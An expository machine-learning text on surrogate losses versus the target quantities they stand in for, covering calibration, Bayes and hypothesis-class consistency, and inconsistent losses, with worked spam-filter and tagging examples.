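# Surrogate losses and the quantities they stand in for

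## Loss functions and the quantities they stand in for

A loss function turns a model's output and the correct answer into a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. Training a model means adjusting it to reduce this number, but the people training it often care about a different quantity. For example, they may want an image classifier to make few mistakes but train it on cross-entropy, which can fall even as the number of mistakes rises. They may want a language model to answer questions but train it to predict the next fragment of a text. Statisticians call a loss that stands in for another a *surrogate loss*, and the loss it replaces the *target loss*.

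### Models, losses and risk

A model is a function $f_\theta$ that depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A simple spam filter might have one parameter for each word in a vocabulary, plus a constant. It adds the constant to the parameters of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero, which makes it a linear classifier. A large language model has billions of parameters and is nonlinear, but the same terms apply to it. The set of functions that a model can represent, over all settings of its parameters, is its *hypothesis class*.

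Write $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ for the loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The *risk* is the expected loss over the distribution $D$ from which examples come:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big]$$

In plain words, it is the loss to expect on a fresh example. The *excess risk* is how far this lies above the lowest achievable value. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so practitioners average the loss over a training set instead and lower that average, $L(\theta)$, by gradient descent:

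$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which $L$ changes with each parameter, and a small enough step against it (of size $\alpha$) reduces $L$. Calculating the gradient over a whole training set takes a lot of computation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the usual remedy, stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a single randomly drawn example, so the steps go against the full gradient only on average.

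For classification the natural target is the *0-1 loss*,

$$\ell_{01}(\hat y, y) = \mathbb{1}\{\hat y \neq y\}$$

which is one for a mistake and zero otherwise. Its risk is the error rate. *Cross-entropy* needs a model that outputs probabilities:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Log loss penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the correct label. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The 0-1 loss is the same at 0.51 and 0.99.

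*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ measures how badly $p$ describes outcomes that follow $q$, and it is zero only when the two agree. The order of the arguments matters. For example, if $q$ is a fair coin and $p$ lands heads nine times in ten, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.37. Expected cross-entropy is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ plus a term that depends only on $q$, the true distribution of the labels, so a model that minimizes one minimizes the other.

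### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning does without the correct label. The system acts, and a person or a program scores what it did. A *policy*

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$; for a language model, $s$ can be a question and $a$ a complete answer. The *reward* $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the score for the action at step $t$. The *expected return*

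$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Here too the code may work on something else. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a widely used training method, PPO, whose code differentiates what they call a "surrogate" objective. To compare versions of it on simulated robots, they scored each run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes.

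Questions with checkable answers give the simplest case, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so the expected return on a question is just $p$, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. If a user may draw several answers independently, the relevant number is

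$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

the chance that at least one of $N$ is correct. A model with $p = 0.1$ has a pass@10 of 65%.

### Why nobody trains on the error rate directly

If the error rate is used as the training loss, gradient descent does nothing. When one parameter of the linear spam filter changes by a millionth, almost certainly every message stays on the same side of the line, so the number of mistakes does not change and the derivative is zero. The number jumps only at settings where a message crosses the line, and there the derivative does not exist. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) describes the gradients as zero everywhere they exist. Gradient descent therefore leaves the parameters unchanged, whether the filter misclassifies 1% of messages or 60%. The error rate over the whole distribution may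 vary smoothly with $\theta$, but this doesn't help, because training estimates the gradient by averaging over examples and every term in the average is zero.

We can avoid the flatness by having the filter block each message at random, with the probability that it assigns to spam. Its chance of a mistake is then $1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which has a usable gradient. This doesn't remove the computational difficulty, which is unrelated to gradients.

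*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows how hard it can be to find an accurate linear classifier, or halfspace, even when one exists. A monomial is a simpler rule, an "and" of yes-or-no conditions, such as "contains *free* and does not contain *meeting*", and every monomial is also a halfspace. For any constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a fraction $1/2 + \epsilon$ of the given examples, even when some monomial is right on $1 - \epsilon$ of them. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this means that even when some linear classifier gets 99% of the examples right, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find one that gets 51% right, unless P = NP. Either blocking every message or blocking none already gets at least 50% right.

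This is a worst-case result, and real mail is not constructed to produce that worst case. The result also covers only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that can return any classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reported no NP-hardness results, only hardness under further assumptions from cryptography and average-case complexity. Small problems can be solved exactly. An algorithm by He and Little takes on the order of $N^{D+1}$ steps for $N$ examples with $D$ features, and they put its worst-case running time at 1.2 seconds for 150 examples with three features. For a filter with 100 word features and about 2,900 messages, the same formula gives around $10^{350}$ steps.

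Practitioners therefore replace the 0-1 loss with a surrogate such as cross-entropy. With labels $y$ coded as $\pm 1$ and a score $s = f_\theta(x)$, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. It is smooth, and for a linear model it is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Divided by $\log 2$, it also lies on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives the usual rationale for such upper bounds, which is that the error rate on the training set cannot exceed the surrogate's average on that set.

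That guarantee is real but weak. An upper bound does not ensure that minimizing the surrogate yields a solution that decreases the error, although *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) describes it as guaranteeing this. Suppose a filter assigns probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 to the correct labels of three messages, so it misclassifies one. After some training, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.20. The average cross-entropy has roughly halved, from 1.98 to 1.01, but the filter now misclassifies all three.

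A better convex surrogate cannot remove the problem for linear classifiers either. Minimizing a convex surrogate is computationally easy, so if the minimizer always came close to the fewest possible mistakes, it would efficiently solve the problem that Feldman and colleagues proved NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, there are data sets on which the linear classifier that minimizes the surrogate has an error rate far from the lowest a linear classifier can achieve. Many surrogates have a more favourable property called Bayes consistency, but it concerns minimization over all functions, not only linear ones. The *surrogate gap* is the shortfall on the target that comes from optimizing the surrogate instead.

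### Four things that "the objective" can mean

Writers on machine learning use the word "objective" for at least four quantities, and a single spam filter can show how they differ. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assembled a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their filter estimated probabilities by counting words, but the example here is a hypothetical linear filter that learns from the same messages by gradient descent on cross-entropy.

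The *computed loss* is the number that the training code differentiates, in this case the cross-entropy on the messages the program has just drawn. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* uses "objective function" for what the optimizer minimizes and distinguishes it from the model's error on new data.

The *implied objective* is the function whose gradient the updates follow on average. Some update rules have no implied objective because they do not follow the gradient of any function. When the program draws messages uniformly, the implied objective is the average cross-entropy over all 2,893 of them. If an engineer worries that spam is rare and makes the program draw spam and legitimate mail equally often, the line of code that computes the loss stays the same. But each spam message now counts, on average, five times as much as each legitimate one, so the filter becomes more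 likely to block mail. Davis and Recht make the corresponding point about reinforcement learning, where designers usually justify the weights on sampled answers as a way to reduce noise, but the choice of weights determines the implied objective.

The *target metric* is the formally defined quantity that the surrogate stands in for. The error rate is the obvious candidate, but it treats a lost letter and a stray advertisement as equally bad. Androutsopoulos and colleagues therefore counted each blocked legitimate message as $\lambda$ mistakes:

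$$\mathrm{WErr} = \frac{\lambda\, n_{L\to S} + n_{S\to L}}{\lambda N_L + N_S}$$

Here $n_{L\to S}$ is the number of legitimate messages blocked, $n_{S\to L}$ is the number of spam messages let through, and $N_L$ and $N_S$ are the totals of each kind. With $\lambda = 1$, their best filter classified 97.1% of messages correctly, compared with 83.4% for no filter. For a system that deletes blocked mail, they set $\lambda = 999$ and required near-certainty that a message was spam before blocking it. Over 99% of the messages the basic version then blocked were spam, but its weighted error was still more than four times that of no filter. One configuration beat having no filter because it blocked no legitimate mail, but the advantage disappeared with a different number of word features or a smaller training set. They concluded that the filter was not viable for such a system.

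Users want to be rid of junk without missing anything that matters. This is the *intended goal*, and $\lambda = 999$ is somebody's guess at it. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argues that accuracy is a misleading way to judge a spam filter, and that only the end user knows how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, losing a message matters little at an address someone keeps for low-priority mail. The content of spam also shifts, as it did in April 2003, when advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards briefly flooded inboxes, so a good score on last year's mail may not predict how well a filter works this year. When optimizing a measurable proxy leaves people short of the intended goal, the shortfall is called a *Goodhart gap*. Training language models on human preferences carries the same risk; Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls their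 reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Given $\lambda$, Androutsopoulos and colleagues block a message when its estimated probability of being spam exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.999 for $\lambda = 999$. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. One standard of accuracy is *probability calibration*, which Hardt and Recht define as $\mathbb{P}[Y = 1 \mid R = r] = r$ for every score $r$. If a spam filter is calibrated, nine in ten of the messages it scores 0.9 are spam.

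*Classification calibration* is a property of a loss function and not of a trained model. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, state the general condition with a "calibration function",

$$\psi(\epsilon, x) = \inf_s \{\delta_\varphi(s, x) : \delta_\ell(s, x) \ge \epsilon\}$$

where $\delta_\varphi$ and $\delta_\ell$ are the excess surrogate loss and excess target loss of a score $s$ at the input $x$. The condition is that $\psi$ be positive for every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$. In other words, a score that leads to a worse decision than necessary must also cost more than necessary in surrogate loss.

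Probability calibration and classification calibration can each occur without the other. A filter that gives every message in the linguistics corpus a spam probability of 0.166, the share of spam there, has perfect probability calibration on that corpus but catches no spam. The hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - ys\}$, used to train support vector machines, is classification-calibrated, although the resulting scores are not probabilities.

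### What depends on the answer

Suppose the filter deletes a job offer. The optimizer may have stopped early, with the training loss still well above its minimum, in which case the remedy is to train for longer. Or the loss may be at its minimum while another setting of the same parameters would make fewer mistakes, in which case the engineers should change the loss. Or perhaps no filter of this kind has a lower error rate, and the job offer is one of the few mistakes left. The metric is then at fault because it counts deleting a job offer the same as any other mistake, and optimizing it further will not help.

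Telling these cases apart requires measurement, but whether one of them counts as a failure of training also depends on what the training was for. If the loss has reached its minimum, an engineer who takes the computed loss to be the objective will say that training succeeded but somebody chose the wrong loss. A colleague who takes the error rate to be the objective will say that training fell short, given the same parameters and the same deleted message.

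## When minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the target loss

The engineer and the colleague would not need to settle their disagreement if minimizing cross-entropy always minimized the error rate too. It does for a model that can represent every function of its input, because cross-entropy is Bayes consistent. The name comes from the *Bayes risk*, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) and *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) show which surrogate losses are Bayes consistent and how far the error rate can be above its minimum when the surrogate is a given distance above its own.

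### One input at a time

Even the best possible filter makes mistakes if the labels are uncertain, as when two people receive the same newsletter and only one considers it spam. Let $\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has the label $+1$. The best decision is $+1$ whenever $\eta$ is above one half. If $\eta = 0.7$, that decision is wrong 30% of the time and the opposite decision is wrong 70% of the time, so a score with the wrong sign adds 0.4 to the error rate at that input. In general, it adds $|2\eta - 1|$.

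The logistic and hinge losses depend only on the product of the label and the score, so we can write them as $\varphi(ys)$. The *conditional risk* is the expected loss of a score $s$ at a single input:

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\varphi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s)$$

If a model can represent every function, its score at one input can be set without changing its score at any other. Minimizing $C_\eta$ separately at each input therefore minimizes the overall risk. This also minimizes the error rate if the best score at every input has the right sign.

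For $\eta = 0.7$, three common losses have different best scores, all of them positive:

| Loss | $\varphi(v)$ | Best score | Risk there | Risk at $s=0$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-v})$ | 0.847 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| Hinge | $\max\{0, 1-v\}$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Squared | $(1-v)^2$ | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.16 |

For the logistic loss, setting the derivative of $C_\eta$ to zero gives $s = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. For the squared loss, the same step gives $s = 2\eta - 1 = 0.4$. For the hinge loss, the conditional risk falls linearly with slope $-0.4$ from $s = -1$ to $s = 1$, where it reaches its minimum.

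Zhang points out that one can turn a logistic or squared-loss score back into a probability. For example, a logistic score of 0.847 gives $1/(1+e^{-0.847})$ and a squared-loss score of 0.4 gives $(1+0.4)/2$, which are both 0.7. The best hinge score is 1 whether $\eta$ is 0.7 or 0.95, so it shows which label is more likely but not how likely it is.

The last column of the table illustrates classification calibration with two labels. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest conditional risk over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest over scores that have the wrong sign or are zero. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ for every $\eta$ other than one half. For these three losses, zero has the lowest conditional risk among scores without the right sign, so the difference in the last column equals $H^-(0.7) - H(0.7)$.

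### The slope at zero

For a convex loss, one derivative decides the matter. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex $\varphi$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $\varphi'(0) < 0$. The reason is visible in the slope of the conditional risk at zero:

$$C_\eta'(0) = \eta\,\varphi'(0) - (1-\eta)\,\varphi'(0) = (2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0)$$

Suppose $\varphi'(0)$ is negative and $\eta$ is above one half. Then the slope of $C_\eta$ at zero is negative, so a small positive score has a lower risk than a score of zero. Because $C_\eta$ is also convex, every negative score has a higher risk than a score of zero. When $\eta$ is below one half, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. If $\varphi'(0)$ were instead zero or positive, no positive score could have a lower risk than a score of zero, even at an input where the label is almost certainly $+1$.

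Minimizing a convex, decreasing surrogate may not minimize classification error if the surrogate isn't differentiable at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2v}$ for $v \le 0$ and $e^{-v}$ for $v > 0$, whose slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$ at zero. At an input with $\eta = 0.6$, raising the score slightly from zero changes the risk at a rate of $-0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = +0.2$. Lowering the score also raises the risk, at a rate of 0.8. The best score is therefore zero, as it is for every $\eta$ from 1/3 to 2/3, and a score of zero doesn't indicate which label is more likely.

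This loss fails even though it is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so being an upper bound is not sufficient for consistency. It is necessary, up to scale, since Bartlett and colleagues also proved that every classification-calibrated loss becomes an upper bound when multiplied by some constant.

### From excess loss to excess error

Write $R$ for the error rate and $R_\varphi$ for the surrogate risk, with a star for the lowest value that any function achieves. A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if, for every distribution and every sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

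$$R_\varphi(f_i) \to R_\varphi^* \quad \text{implies} \quad R(f_i) \to R^*$$

Bartlett and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to classification calibration. If a loss is not calibrated, then at some $\eta$ a wrong-signed score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest conditional risk, so a distribution with only one input, which has that $\eta$, is a counterexample. To prove that calibration is sufficient, they derived an inequality between the two excess risks, which also shows how small the excess surrogate risk must be to guarantee anything useful about the target risk.

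For the logistic loss the derivation takes a few lines. If the score at $x$ has the wrong sign, the excess loss there is at least $C_\eta(0) - H(\eta)$, which is the KL divergence from a coin with bias $\eta$ to a fair coin. Zhang bounds it from below:

$$\log 2 + \eta\log\eta + (1-\eta)\log(1-\eta) \;\ge\; 2\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12\,(2\eta-1)^2$$

Let $e(x)$ be the excess error at $x$, which is $|2\eta-1|$ if the sign is wrong and zero if it is right. Then the excess loss at $x$ is at least $e(x)^2/2$ in both cases. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

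$$R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^* \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(X)^2\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\big(R(f) - R^*\big)^2$$

and therefore

$$R(f) - R^* \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big)}$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A model within 0.02 nats of the minimum has an error rate at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ above the lowest possible. This is a weak guarantee, but the inequality is nearly tight. If $\eta$ is 0.6 at every input and a model gives every input a score just below zero, its excess loss is 0.0201 nats and its excess error is 0.2. To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, training would have to come within 0.00005 nats of the minimum.

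The guarantee is tighter when fewer cases are borderline. Suppose that at every input one of the two labels has a probability of at least 0.9, which is plausible for most mail. Each wrong decision then adds at least 0.8 to the error rate at that input and at least 0.368 nats to the loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats implies an excess error of at most 0.043. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for distributions in which $\eta$ is rarely close to one half.

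For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss, with no square root. The difference from the logistic loss comes from curvature. When $\eta$ is close to one half, the conditional risk has only a slight slope at zero. The logistic loss curves there, so its best score is also close to zero, and moving from zero to that score reduces the risk by an amount proportional to the square of the slope. With the hinge loss, the best score is 1 however slight the slope, so the reduction is proportional to the slope itself.

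This doesn't make the hinge loss better overall, because its corners slow down optimization. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compares the standard rates. After $T$ steps, the excess loss is of order $1/T$ for smooth losses and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the hinge loss, but after conversion to excess error, both are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Mohri and Zhong constructed a loss that combines the faster optimization of smooth losses with the hinge loss's better conversion, by joining a straight line between $-1$ and $1$ to smooth tails. It beat cross-entropy by 2.6% on a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with some labels corrupted. They attribute the gain to the constant gradient near the decision boundary, so the result supports the shape of the loss more than the practical value of the bound.

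The results above concern two labels and the 0-1 loss. In 2007 Ingo Steinwart extended the method to other surrogates and targets, using the calibration function $\psi(\epsilon, x)$ from the general definition of classification calibration. In *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) explain such a function as how accurately one must optimize the surrogate to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum on the target. For example, at an input with $\eta = 0.7$, predicting the less likely label gives an excess error of 0.4. The smallest excess surrogate loss at which this can happen is 0.082 nats, so $\psi$ is 0.082 for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.4. For more than two labels, *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) describes Steinwart's tools as too abstract to give bounds without considerable work on each loss.

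### When one parameter sets every score

The argument so far relies on choosing each score separately, which a linear model can't do. The simplest linear model is $f(x) = wx$. If 90% of the points lie at $x = 1$ with the label $+1$ and 10% lie at $x = 100$ with the label $-1$, any positive $w$ gives both groups positive scores and misclassifies 10% of the points, while any negative $w$ misclassifies 90%.

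The average logistic loss is

$$L(w) = 0.9\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{100w})$$

The slope of $L$ at $w = 0$ is $-0.45 + 5 = 4.55$. The distant points are few, but each contributes a hundred times as much to the slope as a point at $x=1$. Because the slope is positive and $L$ is convex, the minimum lies at a negative $w$, about $-0.030$. There the large group has a score of $-0.03$, narrowly on the wrong side, and the small group has a score of $-3$, on the right side. The average loss is 0.642, compared with 0.693 at $w=0$. Training has minimized the computed loss, but the classifier is wrong on 90% of the points.

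Bartlett and colleagues' theorem still holds. An unrestricted function could separate the two groups and drive the loss to zero, so this classifier's entire loss of 0.642 nats is excess. The square-root bound then limits the excess error to 1.13, which excludes nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Adding a constant to the model would solve this problem, since $wx + b$ can separate two points. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give a construction in which a constant doesn't help. In one version, 90% of the points lie at $x = \pm 0.1$ with a label that matches the sign of $x$, and 10% lie at $x = \pm 1$ with the opposite label, split evenly between the two sides. With a positive $w$, the classifier mislabels 10% of the points. But the average of $yx$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 1 = -0.01$, so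 the logistic loss again has its minimum at a negative $w$, which mislabels 90%. They show that for any convex loss, constructions of this kind can push the error of the minimizer arbitrarily close to 100% while another linear classifier has an error arbitrarily close to zero.

They also identify a condition that rules out such failures. Suppose that every input has length at most 1, and that some linear classifier with weights of length at most $B$ gives all but a fraction $\nu$ of the points a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its hinge loss is zero on those points and at most $B+1$ on the rest, so its average hinge loss is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The classifier that minimizes the average hinge loss can't have a higher average, and since the hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, its error rate is also at most $(B+1)\nu$. With $B = 4$ and $\nu = 1\%$, the bound is 5%. In the example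 with points at $\pm 0.1$, $B$ would have to be 10 and $\nu$ is 10%, so the bound exceeds 100%. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two.

### When the model contains the best classifier

In both examples, the best linear classifier was still worse than the best classifier of any kind. Cheng and Duchi show that the problem doesn't disappear even when the class contains a classifier that makes the best decision at every input.

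An invented example shows how this can happen. Inputs take the values $t = 0$, $1$ and $2$ equally often, and the label is $+1$ with probability 0.95, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively. The best decision is always $+1$, and a linear model $a + bt$ can make it, for instance with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. But the unrestricted minimizer of the logistic loss is the log-odds of the label, which don't lie on a straight line here. The line that minimizes the logistic loss gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.71 and 0.47. The steep fall between the first two inputs pulls the fitted probability at the third below one half, so the model wrongly predicts $-1$ there. Minimizing the surrogate is guaranteed to find the best classifier if the model class contains the surrogate's unrestricted minimizer, but not if it merely contains a function with the right signs.

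Proposition 4 of Cheng and Duchi concerns linear classifiers of the form $\mathrm{sign}(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$. For any convex, nonnegative margin loss, any non-zero vector $\theta^\star$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, they construct a distribution on which $\theta^\star$ makes the best decision at every input. Yet every minimizer $\theta_\varphi$ of the surrogate risk has a higher error rate, and

$$|\cos\angle(\theta_\varphi, \theta^\star)| \le \epsilon$$

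With $\epsilon = 0.01$, training finds a vector within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular to the correct one. More data does not help, because the result holds for the exact minimizer over the whole distribution.

To fix this, Cheng and Duchi keep the same loss but train on the majority vote of $m$ independent labels for each input. In the case with three inputs, the majority of five labels is $+1$ with probability 0.999, 0.593 and 0.593. The fitted probability at $t = 2$ rises to 0.51, just enough to correct the mistake; with three labels per input it would still be 0.49. Cheng and Duchi prove that as $m$ grows, the minimizer's error rate approaches that of $\theta^\star$ and the angle between the two vectors shrinks to zero. They extend the result on error rates to more than two classes, provided no input has a tie for the most probable label.

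The method works because the majority label is almost certain when $m$ is large. Multiplying $\theta^\star$ by a large enough number brings the surrogate loss close to zero, and any other classifier with a loss that low must agree with $\theta^\star$ almost everywhere. The method works only if the class contains a classifier that is right everywhere. In the example with points at 1 and 100, the labels are already certain, so voting would leave them unchanged and $wx$ still could not fit them.

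Voting also has drawbacks. At an input where $\eta$ is 0.51, it takes about 6,800 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The trained model's probabilities no longer estimate $\eta$, because they now estimate the outcome of a vote. They can't be used in a spam filter that should delete a message only when the probability of spam is at least 99.9%.

### Bounds for a particular hypothesis class

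Bayes consistency, Zhong (2025) argues in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, is not relevant to learning with a restricted hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. Zhong cites experiments from 2013 in which Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found that losses without the property could perform much better than one that had it. The alternative is to compare a function with the best that its own class can do. An *$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound* has the form

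$$R(h) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h) - R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal{H}} + M_\varphi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

where $R^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal{H}}$ are the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk within the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0) = 0$. The terms $M$ and $M_\varphi$ are *minimizability gaps*. For a loss $\ell$, Mohri and Zhong define the gap as

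$$M_\ell(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h,X,Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h,X,Y)\mid X\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the lowest loss that a single member of the class can achieve over all inputs. The second is the lowest loss the class could achieve if each input could use a different member. The gap is therefore the extra loss from having to use one function for every input.

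For $f(x) = wx$ and the points at 1 and 100, we can calculate everything. A single $w$ gets the logistic loss down to 0.642, but with a different $w$ at each point it could be arbitrarily close to zero, so the surrogate gap term $M_\varphi$ is 0.642. For the error rate, the corresponding figures are 0.1 and zero, so $M$ is 0.1. With $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$, the inequality for the trained classifier reads

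$$0.9 - 0.1 + 0.1 \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(0 + 0.642)} \approx 1.13$$

The bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out the failure. The classifier has zero excess loss within its class, and the gap alone is large enough to allow an error rate of 90%.

When the surrogate's gap is zero, in contrast, minimizing the surrogate risk within the class also minimizes the error rate there. An example is the class of all functions whose scores stay between $-1$ and $1$. At an input with $\eta = 0.95$, the logistic loss is lower at a score of 2.9 than at any score the class allows, so the class can't reach the unrestricted minimum. But one member can have the best allowed score at every input, so the gap is zero, and those scores all have the right sign. Mohri and Zhong note that the gap is never larger than the difference between the best in the class and the best of all functions, and is generally smaller.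 An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound thus gives more precise information than a bound for unrestricted functions. Whether it guarantees a low error rate still depends on the gap, which is hard to know in practice because calculating it requires the true distribution.

### Inconsistent losses in common use

With more than two labels, minimizing a convex surrogate can fail to minimize the target loss even when the model can be any function. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, recall that several widely used multiclass losses are not calibrated for the 0-1 loss. Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss, for example, penalizes a model unless the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all scores are equal, the expected loss is 1. Raising the score of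 the likeliest class by a small amount $a$ increases the expected loss to $0.4(1-a) + 0.6(1+a) = 1 + 0.2a$. The expected loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so minimizing it does not identify the likeliest class. The same happens whenever no class has a probability above one half. Cheng and Duchi prove that no convex surrogate is consistent for one natural way of ranking three or more items from single pairwise comparisons.

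Many practitioners in language processing use a surrogate loss without knowing that it can be inconsistent with their target. In named-entity recognition, a program marks the names of people, places and organizations by tagging each word B for the beginning of a name, I for the inside of a name, or O for outside any name. The tags depend on one another, because an I can only follow a B or another I. The usual training loss adds up a separate cross-entropy for each word and does not account for this dependence. *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* (Corro, 2023) proved that such a loss is not Bayes consistent when the target is to get the whole sequence right.

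The proof is a sentence of two words, whose possible taggings have these probabilities:

| Tagging | BI | BB | BO | OB | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The best prediction is BI, a single name of two words. Minimizing the separate cross-entropies gives each tag a score equal to the logarithm of its own probability at that position. The first word is B with probability 0.65. The second is B with probability 0.4, the total for BB and OB, and I with probability 0.3. Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the program therefore outputs BB, two names of one word each, which is wrong 80% of the time, whereas BI would be wrong 70% of the time.

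The problem does not come from the form of the scores either, since Corro shows that a loss over whole sequences, applied to the same kind of scores, gives BI the highest total. But that loss has to be computed word by word, which is slow on graphics processors, while the separate losses can be computed in parallel. Corro cites the code for the language model BERT in the Transformers library as an example that uses the separate losses.

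Whether the separate losses are consistent also depends on the target. If the target is the number of correct tags, BB is the better answer because it gets $0.65 + 0.4 = 1.05$ tags right on average, while BI gets 0.95. In this example, the separate losses suit that metric and are inconsistent only with the stricter one.

Corro reports a similar proof for dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. In earlier parsing experiments, a loss over whole structures had given better results than separate losses, but systems with separate losses were still among the most accurate available. Corro concedes that this calls into question whether Bayes consistency is the right property to require. Osokin and colleagues give one reason why an inconsistent loss may be better. They call a surrogate consistent up to a level if minimizing it brings the excess target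 loss down to that level, but not necessarily further. In one of their examples, minimizing the inconsistent surrogate is not guaranteed to bring the excess below 0.2. Above that level, its calibration function grows exponentially faster than that of a consistent alternative, so it can be optimized much less accurately and still reach a given target loss.

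## Cross-entropy and classification accuracy

Cross-entropy and the hinge loss are both Bayes consistent, which means that minimizing the expected value of either one over all possible models gives the highest achievable accuracy. Minimizing cross-entropy also requires the model to give each label its true probability, which is not necessary for accuracy.

### Why the true probability has the lowest loss

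*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss *proper* if forecasting the true distribution of the labels minimizes the expected loss, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does. Statisticians also call a proper loss a *proper scoring rule*.

For two classes, one derivative proves that cross-entropy is strictly proper. Suppose the label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, and the model states the probability $p$. The expected loss and its slope are

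$$L_\eta(p) = -\eta\log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p), \qquad L_\eta'(p) = \frac{p-\eta}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is positive, so the loss decreases in $p$ when $p < \eta$ and increases when $p > \eta$. Its only minimum is therefore at $p = \eta$.

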